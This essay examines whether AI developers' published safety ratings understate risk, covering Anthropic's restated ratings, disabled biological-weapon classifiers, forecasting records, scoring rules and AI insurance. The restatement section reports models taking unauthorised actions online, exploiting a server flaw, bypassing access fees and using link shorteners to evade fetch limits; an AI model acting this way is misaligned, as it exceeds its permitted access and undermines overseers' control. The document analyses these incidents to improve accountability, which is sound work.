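| A campaigner warns of disaster | Overstating risk | Little | Hardly at all |

The argument fits best when a company that keeps its weights private says that a valuable model falls just short of a threshold. In that case, the first premise is strong and the fourth mostly holds, despite METR's work. The third is the least certain, because US authorities and Anthropic's new shareholders have only recently gained a reason to test the company's claims. It is also the most likely to change, since a single court judgment against a misleading safety rating would give every developer a clearer idea of the possible consequences of understating a risk.

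## What later evidence has done to published safety claims

The four premises give a reason to expect AI companies to understate risk. To find out whether they have, we need to compare what they published with evidence that emerged later. Most changes companies have made to their own ratings do not show that the earlier rating was wrong, even though such changes look like the best evidence.

### Restatements and new ratings

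Suppose a fire inspector rates a building's risk as "very low" in February and "low" in August. If the tenants brought in gas heaters in April, both ratings may have been right. But if the inspector learns in August that someone disconnected the sprinklers in May of the previous year, the February rating was too low, and the inspector should correct it. Correcting it is a restatement because it changes the claim for its original date, while issuing the August rating only adds a rating for a new date.

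If an inspector rates a building as safe on the assumption that its sprinklers work, and they don't, the rating is wrong even if the building never burns down. Restatements can reveal such mistakes before a disaster happens. This makes them especially useful for judging claims about catastrophes, which are so rare that a few months without one prove almost nothing. Restatements don't reveal motives, since the inspector may not have known that the sprinklers were broken.

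Criticism of a rating is weaker evidence than a restatement, because a poorly supported rating can still be right. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. Agreement from a reviewer who has no new facts is also limited evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report, so they could test the company's reasoning but could not discover that a safeguard wasn't working.

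### Anthropic's misalignment ratings

Anthropic has rated the risk of catastrophe from its models' own misaligned behaviour several times since October 2025.

| Published | Main models covered | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4, as of summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
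| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, as of 15 July | Low |

Each rating covers newer models than the one before, so the rise may reflect a real change. A more capable model can do more damage if it is misaligned, even if misalignment is no more likely. Anthropic described the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as larger than the next one. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent and Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

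Anthropic also changed what it was rating. In February, it called the category "sabotage" and included harm from "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". By August, it called the category "misalignment in high-stakes settings", and Mowshowitz notes that it excluded honest mistakes and sloppy code. That should have lowered the rating, but another change should have raised it. Anthropic's separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6 had set aside threats in which deliberate harm by humans plays a central role, whereas the August report has a section on misalignment that someone engineers on purpose, for example by poisoning a model's training data.

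Anthropic attributed the rise to uncertainty. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests and added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'." That is hard to reconcile with the August argument, where Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The overall risk can't be lower than one of its parts, so, as Mowshowitz points out, this rating alone keeps it from being "very low". If so, the rise may reflect a change in which risks the company counted as much as any new evidence.

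The incidents came to light after 15 July, the date to which the rating applies, but before the company published the report on 14 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes three cases the company disclosed on 30 July, in which a configuration mistake had given models internet access, from one the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. In the institute's test, the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where it took unauthorised actions.

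If any of the models in these incidents was already in use in February, its behaviour is evidence about the February rating. Incidents discovered later also bear on judgements that relied on an apparent lack of them. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Those weeks are reassuring only if people would have noticed an incident, and Anthropic found its first three incidents by going back through old transcripts.

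But Anthropic raised the rating for July without restating the one for February, so the change does not show that the earlier ratings were wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further cases, in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and reported minimal real-world impact. They show that models sometimes work around restrictions, which Anthropic already accepted, but they don't show how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe.

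The rating for automated research probably rose as well. A cybersecurity blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes it as staying at "low", but the February report had rated it "very low". If the blog is right about August, Anthropic again raised a rating for a new date without revising the earlier one.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

In February, Anthropic described the risk of its models helping with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It now considers the risk at that time to have been "low", The Next Web reports.

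The February rating relied partly on classifiers, separate programs that monitor a model's conversations and block answers that would help someone make such a weapon. Anthropic first deployed models with this protection in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and judge their answers. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no later check of the logs could have revealed the problem.

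About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they had around 133 million exchanges with the models. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many vendors could not have screened out even the individuals and small groups that this category of risk mainly concerns. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

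A more specific claim in the February report also turned out to be wrong. Anthropic listed the people who could use its models without the classifiers: up to 10,000 at a life sciences company, government customers with security clearances, and "a few hundred total users" elsewhere. It said it checked such users manually. The list left out the contractors because the company had not considered the feedback platforms a source of risk. The 50,000 had access at some point during the eleven months, so fewer would have had it on any given day, but they probably still far outnumbered the few hundred.

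The risk from the missing classifiers depends on how much the models could help someone acquire a biological weapon. In a trial described in the February report, people had two days to plan how to acquire one. Those who used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for those who had only the internet, but every participant made critical errors. The contractors' models were probably still trained to refuse harmful requests, so they would have been less helpful than the model in the trial.

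After Anthropic discovered the gap, it searched for misuse by having another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had written during the period and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers to test a model. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

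The red-teaming sample leaves some doubt. If about 35 of the 378 transcripts had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in twenty. A contractor who wanted forbidden information might well have preferred a red-teaming job, because harmful questions would not have stood out there.

The first step of the search matters more, because staff read only what the model had flagged. If Sonnet 5 recognised 80 percent of harmful transcripts, it would have had a 20 percent chance of missing a single one, but only a 0.03 percent chance of missing all of five independent ones. The search is therefore good evidence against widespread misuse but weaker evidence against one careful person. Someone who disguised every request in the same way might have escaped detection every time.

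Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This reasoning relies on an assumption from February that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. Anthropic said then that it had no confident view on whether such a person could get a detailed plan in a single session.

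Restating the rating upwards is consistent with concluding that the mistake probably did no harm. The restatement concerns how well the company was protected in February, when it could not know who was using the platforms, while the conclusion about harm is based on the search, which looked at what those people did.

The Next Web reports that the discovery also made Anthropic think its safeguards were more likely to have similar faults it does not know about. Suppose we are 90 percent sure that a company checks its safeguards carefully. A careful company leaves a gap of this kind in 5 percent of its systems, and a careless one in 50 percent. Before we look, the probability of a gap in any given system is 9.5 percent. After finding one, we should think the company slightly more likely to be careless than careful, and the probability of a gap in the next system rises to about 29 percent. This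 may be why the rating did not return to "very low" after Anthropic turned the classifiers back on. The blog on cybersecurity lists this category among those that had moved up by August.

A second failure on the same platforms is evidence about Anthropic's protection in the spring more than about the February rating, because it happened mostly or entirely after February. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

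The restated rating is the clearest case so far of an AI company understating a risk in public. Anthropic forgot a route by which people could reach its models, the same kind of honest omission that made the Reactor Safety Study's estimate too low. A company could also forget a safeguard and so overstate a risk, but it is more likely to remember protections it built itself. The restated rating is not evidence that Anthropic understated the risk on purpose or because of commercial pressure, but incentives could still affect how hard a company looks for routes it may have missed.

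### Silence from other developers

The Next Web wrote in August that no rival of Anthropic had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. That would include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but the claim comes from a news article, not a systematic search.

A company can correct a past safety claim only if the claim was definite and dated, so a developer that publishes only a general assurance has nothing to correct. OpenAI's framework allows corrections because it classifies models by whether they have reached "High" or "Critical" capability. If OpenAI released a model as below "High" and later found that it had been "High" all along, it could correct the original classification.

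Accounts of incidents are more common than restatements. In a letter to Anthropic, US Representative Casar (2026) cites OpenAI's report that one of its teams saw a model communicate without authorisation in late May, but nobody escalated it. This shows that the company failed to recognise a warning sign, but not that a published rating was wrong. Casar's main complaint was that Anthropic had not answered his question about how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year. Without such a count, outsiders can't tell whether the incidents a company discloses are rare exceptions or a few among many.

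A company may have issued no restatements because its claims were right, because it never checked them, or because it checked and did not publish what it found. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a company's risk rating contains a serious hidden error. If the company does a search that would find half of such errors and promises to publish any it finds, the lack of a restatement lowers that chance to 25 percent. If it never searches, or would not publish what it found, the chance stays at 40 percent. We can't interpret the lack of restatements from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI without knowing how each looks for mistakes.

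Counting restatements would also make the most open company look like the worst. Mowshowitz thought moderately better of Anthropic after the August report, provided the company is not leaving out the worst mistakes. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. Anthropic said it published its failures partly so that other developers might check for the same gaps. If readers treated every restatement as proof of unusual carelessness, those developers would have a reason not to look.

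### Forecasters whose predictions came due

Independent forecasters' records are easier to check because some of their predictions about AI had fixed dates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions) to estimate risks to humanity. It also asked them about nearer events so it could score some answers within a few years.

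Results the institute published in 2025 showed that both groups had expected slower progress than occurred on four questions about AI. Three were about scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and the fourth was about when AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7 percent chance to AI doing as well as it did, and specialists 24.6 percent. For the Olympiad, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 percent. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, while the typical superforecaster had expected it in 2035 and the typical specialist in 2030.

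All the errors were in the same direction, but the four questions are not independent evidence. Language models improved at many tasks at once, so anyone who underestimated that general improvement would have been wrong on every question. If we treat the four errors as a single surprise, the superforecasters had given it about a one-in-ten chance, and outcomes that unlikely happen fairly often to well-calibrated forecasters.

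These people also had no AI products to sell, so a commercial motive can't explain their error. Experts and good general forecasters can underestimate AI's abilities because progress is faster than they are used to. A developer could honestly underestimate a model's dangerous abilities for the same reason, and the mistake would look the same as one with a commercial motive. Forecasts made since 2022 may have a different bias, because people surprised by rapid progress can correct too little or too much.

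We can learn much less from the results about the risk of catastrophe. The typical superforecaster in 2022 put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the typical AI specialist put it at 3 percent. The institute found no clear connection between how accurate people were on the short-term questions and how much long-term danger they expected. Specialists did better on the four AI questions, which is a slight reason to take their concern more seriously, but people who correctly predict how quickly AI will improve may still misjudge its effects.

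### What evaluation reports leave out

Developers can also mislead readers by publishing an accurate result without the details needed to judge it. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined how often these details are missing. They combined about 102,000 published results from a public collection to which 30 organisations had contributed. The results covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. They matched different names for the same model or test, then checked what information accompanied each score.

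In 96.5 percent of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the wording of the instructions, the limit on answer length, or how much randomness the model used. Where developers and outside evaluators had both reported results for the same model and test, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6 percent of the settings and the developers supplied none. The typical benchmark's documentation had only 10.7 percent of the information on the researchers' list.

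It can also be unclear from a score which questions the model answered. In an example from Reuel and colleagues, a result for OpenAI's GPT-5 on a well-known mathematics benchmark was actually for a 500-question version of it. A reader who compared this with another model's result on the full benchmark would be comparing two different tests.

For 98.2 percent of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so there was no other score to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported results on the same measure, the results differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases. The collection does not contain every published result, so the true share with scores from more than one party may be higher. Organisations may also be more likely to repeat a test when they doubt the first result, which would make disagreement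 look more common than it is.

These figures show that developers have plenty of opportunity to slant their results, but not that they do. The differences between reporters could be noise or honest differences in method. A simple test would be to count how often the developer's result was the more flattering, across all cases where a developer and an outsider measured the same thing. Without bias, this should happen about half the time. The study's headline findings do not include that count, and they cover benchmarks of all kinds, most of which have little to do with danger.

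*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) has clearer evidence about the direction of error. It concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. The paper found that some developers could test several versions in private and publish only the scores they liked, and that Meta had tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 equally good versions received scores that differed only by chance, the highest score would, on average, be about two standard deviations above their true level. This is the winner's curse again, with the developer choosing between test results instead of projects.

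A high score on Chatbot Arena is good publicity, so when developers choose which results to publish, the published scores exaggerate their models' abilities. On a test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, a developer would usually prefer a low score, so the same freedom to choose would make the model look safer than it is. The paper did not study such tests, but it shows that developers choose between results when they can.

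If a company skips a risk assessment when it releases a model, there is no assessment to compare with what happened later, and the company's record contains one fewer claim that could turn out to be wrong. An online post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, alleges that Anthropic broke its own policy when it deployed Mythos Preview in April 2026. The policy requires the company to explain how a new model changes the analysis in its last risk report if the model is "significantly more capable" than those the report covered. The post is one critic's reading of the policy, and Anthropic did publish a report on the model's misalignment risk that month.

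### Claims and findings so far

| Claim | Later finding | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's misalignment ratings, October 2025 to April 2026: "very low" | "Low" for July 2026, with newer models and a changed definition | Not established |
| Anthropic, February 2026: "very low" risk from automated research | METR found the supporting argument inadequate | Not established |
| Anthropic, February 2026: "very low" risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic restated the rating for the same date as "low" | Understated risk |
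| Forecasters in 2022: chances of rapid AI progress | AI did better than most expected on four questions | Understated ability |
| Developers' benchmark scores in general | Settings usually missing, and different reporters often disagree | Not established |
| Developers' scores on Chatbot Arena | Some developers chose which private results to publish | Probably overstated ability |

Only one row contains a developer's safety rating that later evidence showed to be wrong. Suppose one theory is that wrong ratings are equally likely to overstate or understate the risk, and another is that three-quarters of them understate it. A single correction towards higher risk favours the second theory by only 1.5 to 1, so someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now be 60 percent confident in the second. It would take eight independent corrections, all towards higher risk, to favour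 it by more than 20 to 1.

Even eight cases could mislead, because companies look for safeguards that have failed and seldom for evidence that an old rating overstated the risk. Most of the errors they find will therefore be understatements. Choosing past ratings at random, and checking each one equally hard for overstated and understated risk, would give a fairer sample.

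## Scoring rules

A scoring rule ties a payment to a forecast before anyone knows the outcome, whereas a check on past ratings finds an error only after people have acted on it. The rule needs a numerical probability rather than a label such as "very low", and an event that will clearly have happened or not by a set date.

Many simple scoring rules would make forecasts worse. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 5 percent chance, and must pay a fine equal to the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecaster reports 5 percent, the fine is 0.95 one time in twenty and 0.05 otherwise, an average of 0.095. If the forecaster reports zero, the average fine is only 0.05. Forecasters who want to minimize their fines would therefore report zero for every danger they consider unlikely, even when they don't believe it is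 impossible.

A proper scoring rule is a formula that scores forecasts so that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

### Two proper scores

Let p be the probability the forecaster believes and r the one the forecaster reports. The quadratic score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, charges (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. The forecaster therefore expects to pay

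p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The report r does not affect the last term, and the squared term is smallest when r equals p, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they actually believe.

The logarithmic score charges −ln r if the event happens and −ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. The expected charge is −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r), and its slope as r changes is

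(r − p)/(r(1 − r)).

The slope is negative when r is below p and positive when r is above it, so the expected penalty is again lowest when the forecaster reports p, their honest probability.

The table shows what happens to a forecaster who believes 5 percent but reports 1 percent.

| Charge | Quadratic, report 5% | Quadratic, report 1% | Logarithmic, report 5% | Logarithmic, report 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
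| Event doesn't happen | 0.0025 | 0.0001 | 0.051 | 0.010 |
| Event happens | 0.9025 | 0.9801 | 2.996 | 4.605 |
| Average, if 5% is right | 0.0475 | 0.0491 | 0.199 | 0.240 |

A forecaster who shades, reporting a lower probability than they believe, scores better 19 times out of 20 but worse on average. Shading raises the expected penalty by about 3 percent under the quadratic rule and 21 percent under the logarithmic rule. If each unit of score is worth $1 million, it costs an average of $1,600 under the quadratic rule and about $41,000 under the logarithmic rule. The logarithmic penalty also has no upper limit, and it is infinite if a forecaster reports zero and the event happens.

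A proper scoring rule can fail to encourage honest forecasts if only the best scorer wins a prize. Suppose ten colleagues all believe an event has a 5 percent chance of happening. If nine report 5 percent and one reports zero, the one who reports zero has a 95 percent chance of winning the whole prize, whereas reporting 5 percent like the others would earn a tenth of it. Paying each colleague according to their own score removes this reason to understate a risk.

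### When a low number is worth money

Both proofs assume that the forecaster cares only about the score, but a developer also cares what people do with its forecast. Anthropic warned investors that delaying or restricting a release for more testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

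Suppose a company loses $20 million for each percentage point of risk it admits, or $2 billion per unit of probability. This invented figure is modest for a company with billions in quarterly revenue. The company believes the risk is 5 percent, and a regulator charges it a stake of S dollars for each unit of score.

Under the quadratic score, the earlier formula for the biased report implies that the company lowers its report by $2 billion/(2S). The stake S must be $2 billion/0.02, or $100 billion, to limit the reduction to one percentage point, so that the company reports 4 percent. With a stake of $20 billion or less, the company does best to report zero.

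Under the logarithmic score, the company stops shading when one more step would add as much to the expected charge as it saves, which happens at

S × (p − r)/(r(1 − r)) = 2 billion.

With p at 0.05 and r at 0.04, S is 2 billion × 0.0384/0.01, or about $7.7 billion.

The stakes differ by a factor of 13 because the quadratic score penalizes a move from 5 percent to 4 no more than a move from 50 to 49. The logarithmic score depends on proportional changes, and a move from 5 to 4 removes a fifth of the stated risk. If the company believed the risk was 50 percent, the logarithmic stake would be about $50 billion, half the quadratic one. The logarithmic score's advantage grows as events become rarer. Preventing a company from reporting less than half of what it believes takes a logarithmic stake of about $2 billion whether the belief is 5 percent or 0.1 percent, while the quadratic stake rises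 from $40 billion at 5 percent to $2 trillion at 0.1 percent.

The company would owe the stake multiplied by its score, though, rather than the stake itself. If it reported 4 percent and the event happened, it would pay about $92 billion under the quadratic score and $25 billion under the logarithmic one. Few companies would sign a contract that risked even the smaller sum.

A threshold makes the problem harder. Suppose any report of 4 percent or more delays a release by a month and costs the company $560 million. A company that believes the risk is 5 percent can avoid the whole cost by reporting just under 4 percent. To deter this, the stake would have to be about $460 billion under the logarithmic score and $5.6 trillion under the quadratic score.

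The sums are much more manageable for individuals. An employee who owned a millionth of Anthropic, worth about $1.8 million on its first day of trading, would bear $20 of a $20 million loss, so every dollar figure in the first example shrinks by a factor of a million. A logarithmic stake of $7,700 would limit the shading to one point, and the employee would owe about $25,000 if the event happened. For an outsider who gains nothing from the release, any stake makes an honest forecast the best strategy, and the stake only has to be large enough to make careful work worthwhile.

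A company could therefore collect scored forecasts from individual staff and outsiders and publish them beside its official rating. Managers should not be able to see who made each forecast, because staff have their careers to lose as well as the value of their shares, as the example of stock analysts showed.

Another approach is to compensate forecasters for what they would lose from the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for an expert who cares what the decision maker will do with the forecast. In the example here, a regulator could refund the company $20 million for each point of risk it admits, which would remove its reason to understate the risk. But the regulator would have to know that admitting each point costs the company $20 million. If it cost only $15 million, the refund would reward the company for exaggerating the risk.

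### Questions for a risk report

The best questions to score concern precursors and have an answer within a year. These could accompany a report like Anthropic's.

| Question for the next twelve months | Claim it tests | Who resolves it |
|---|---|---|
| Will an audit find that a listed safeguard did not run for 24 hours or more on a system it was supposed to cover? | The safeguards are switched on | An outside auditor who can inspect the company's systems |
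| Will hired attackers get a complete answer to a forbidden biological question within 200 hours of trying? | The safeguards resist attack | Biologists outside the company, with a marking scheme fixed in advance |
| Will a model take an unauthorised action on another organisation's computers? | The model stays within its limits | A standing panel that reviews incident records |
| Will a new test, which played no part in the release decision, put the model above a capability threshold? | The model is below the threshold | A government institute or outside evaluator |

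The company should give a probability for each question, and so should people with no stake in the release. If the company gave the first question 2 percent and a panel of outsiders gave it 20 percent, readers would see before the year began that the two disagreed. Anthropic's missing classifiers would have resolved the first question as "yes".

Because the first question uses the word "find", the company could cheat by not looking, so the auditor needs a fixed schedule of checks that the company cannot shorten. Reading logs would not be enough, because the setting that disabled Anthropic's classifiers also disabled their logging. The auditor could send harmless messages designed to set off the classifier and see whether it reacts.

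A company could also delay discovering a failure until the year was over, so the question should count failures that occurred during the year and allow several more months to find them. Disputes over wording are another danger, since NASA could remove cracked turbine blades from its failure count by changing the definition. Whoever resolves the questions should publish examples of what counts before anyone forecasts, and the company should not be able to replace that person after an unwelcome decision.

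Outsiders should write most of the questions, because a company that chose its own could pick ones with nearly certain answers and score very well. The company's score is best compared with the panel's score on the same questions. Apart from the company itself, nobody who resolves the questions or can affect the answers should have a stake in them. An engineer who would earn money from a safeguard failure, for example, might be slow to repair the safeguard.

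A single report would not contain enough questions to establish a record. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes around 100 questions to reliably distinguish skilled forecasters from lucky ones. Suppose a company gives 5 percent to every question when the true chance is 15 percent. With 20 questions, we would expect three failures, but a calibrated company would have three or more about 8 percent of the time. With 100 questions, we would expect 15, and a calibrated company would have at least that many only about once in 7,000 tries. These figures assume independent questions, and ten questions about the same classifier would provide much less evidence than ten independent ones. Even a good record would not show how often precursors lead to disaster.

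### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Some researchers propose scoring forecasters against each other on questions that may never resolve. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit forecasters with good records, divide them into two groups that cannot communicate, and pay each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and answer honestly should try to estimate the true answer, because the other group's median will probably be close to it.

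They tested this on questions that did resolve. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers told one group that they would score it on the outcomes, and another on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In each of these groups, the five people with the best scores would win $100. People in a control group could win the same prizes by lottery.

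On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for people scored on outcomes, −0.52 for those scored on the panel and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the figures were −0.61, −0.51 and −0.32. Reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring on the main measure and slightly worse on the second. On both, it did better than the control group, which was not rewarded for accuracy.

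But the superforecasters in this experiment knew that the researchers would score them on the real outcomes, so the other participants were trying to match people who had a direct reason to be right. On a question about catastrophe this century, neither group would have that reason, so the experiment did not test the case where reciprocal scoring is most needed.

In a second study, conducted in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change the total. Nobody could ever check most of the estimates, because they concerned policies that the government might not adopt. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020.

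The forecasters were less accurate about total deaths, which people could check. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the country reported almost 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by late September. The 2020 result was within the range they thought plausible. Still, two teams that agreed closely about policies were both far too optimistic about deaths, and rewarding them for matching each other could not correct an error they shared.

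The main objection to the method is that it rewards agreement, and people can agree on a wrong answer. Karger and colleagues give the example of three people asked how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They might all say zero to save effort, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work. If the prize depends only on agreement, nobody gains by changing their answer while the other two keep theirs.

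Forecasters who want to match each other's reports can still end up reporting what they believe if they also care a little about accuracy. Suppose everyone believes a risk is 5 percent but expects the others to report 1 percent, and cares three times as much about matching them as about being right. With squared penalties, each person's best report is (5 + 3 × 1)/4, or 2 percent. If everyone then expects 2 percent, the best report rises to 2.75 percent. Repeating this reasoning moves the reports towards the shared belief of 5 percent, whether or not that belief is correct. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, although the average difference was small.

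Private information is a more serious difficulty for AI safety. Under reciprocal scoring, someone who knows that a safeguard is broken, and expects the other group not to know, scores better by forecasting as if it worked. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5 percent. But if a company keeps the fact confidential, all outsiders miss it, however many there are. Reciprocal scoring is therefore better suited to judging public evidence than to discovering what a company knows.

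Other kinds of peer prediction (scoring people by comparing their answers with those of others) are designed to avoid rewarding simple agreement. In the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, people give their own answer and also predict how many others will give each answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 30 percent of a company's staff say a safeguard is unreliable, but staff predicted on average that only 10 percent would, the critics score well despite being a minority. The method works because people who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so they expect an honest answer to score well. Karger and colleagues cite an experiment by Frank and others in which the Bayesian truth serum made answers to online surveys more honest. The method could help a company discover doubts that staff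 keep to themselves, although honest answers can still be wrong.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) suggests using such scores alongside ordinary accuracy scores, for example to find people who can predict which explanations or safety measures other forecasters will find most valuable. This use is more modest because the group's judgment only guides research and isn't used in place of the truth.

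### Insurance as a forecast with money behind it

An insurer that covers an AI developer also makes a forecast when it sets the premium. If it charges $1 million a year for $100 million of cover against an event with a 5 percent yearly chance, it will lose $4 million a year on average. If it charges much more than $5 million, a rival can undercut it. The insurer gains only the premium from a model's release, so its price could be a less biased estimate of risk than the developer's rating.

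The price can still be wrong, because the insurer with the lowest estimate of the risk usually wins the customer, which is another form of the winner's curse. If the insured event is rare, the insurer may not discover its mistake for decades. The developer also has a reason to look safe to its insurer, since with $300 million of cover, each extra percentage point of yearly risk adds about $3 million to a fair premium. Insurers can often refuse to pay customers who hid something important, but only if they find out.

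Insurance cover for AI risks is small so far. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. In September 2026, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) still put the highest publicly known cover for leading developers in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Businesses that use AI could buy specialist policies, but these paid at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. More than 60 American insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from other policies. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

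Allen attributes the shortage partly to the risk that many losses could occur together. Insurers can cover many house fires because most houses don't burn in the same year, but a fault in one widely used model could harm thousands of customers at once. Insurers also know much less than developers about how the models work. A June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which Allen quotes, concluded that insurers are left to "price uncertainty rather than risk." A high premium may therefore reflect the insurer's ignorance more than the danger.

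OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are insurance companies that a business owns and uses to insure itself. A captive can spread the cost of an accident over several years. But a developer that sets its own premium and pays it to its own subsidiary gets no outside opinion of its risk unless the captive passes some of that risk to other insurers.

Even an ordinary policy covers only what the policyholder may have to pay, which can be far less than the harm. Allen reports that OpenAI's standard contract limits its liability to a business customer to what that customer paid in the previous twelve months. The premium for OpenAI's insurance would then not reflect most of that customer's loss.

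Insurance for company directors comes closer to pricing the safety claims themselves, because it can pay out when shareholders sue over misleading statements. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing disclosed rising costs for this insurance. But the price also depends on the company's size and the other reasons shareholders might sue, so outsiders can't use it to judge any particular rating.

### Catastrophe bonds

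Investors could provide money that insurers won't. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers issue catastrophe bonds, like those that already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund, and the developer pays them yearly interest. If a defined disaster happens, some or all of the fund goes towards the damage, and the investors lose that money.

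The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of the fund a year and would demand an additional four to six times that amount because the risk is so uncertain, so the developer would pay 10 to 14 percent a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million. That is similar to the insurance coverage OpenAI reportedly has, but far smaller than the losses its critics worry about.

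The bonds' interest rate would be a public price that changed as evidence arrived, but outsiders couldn't calculate the risk from the rate alone, because it also depends on how much extra investors demand. If they demand four times the expected yearly loss on top of the loss itself, a 12 percent rate implies an expected loss of 2.4 percent. The same rate implies 1.7 percent if they demand six times the loss, and 4 percent if they demand two times. Past catastrophe bonds have paid two to five times. AI Frontiers suggests that a failure to sell the bonds could mean the danger is greater than developers assumed. It could equally mean that investors found the terms confusing, or disliked a bond that would lose value just as their technology shares fell.

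A bond also needs a way to decide whether the disaster has happened. Investors could wait for a court to award damages, which would be accurate but slow. They could choose an event that is easy to measure, such as a model gaining unauthorised control of a set amount of computing power, but that event and a disaster could each occur without the other. Or the bond could pay out when total AI losses across the industry pass a threshold. That avoids arguments over which developer was responsible, but it weakens each developer's reason to be careful.

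Researchers disagree about whether insurance will make AI developers safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that liability insurers probably won't price AI cover in a way that encourages firms to reduce the danger. A reply published by LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that insurance could help more than they suggest if policymakers intervene. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that cover in the billions is achievable by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates.

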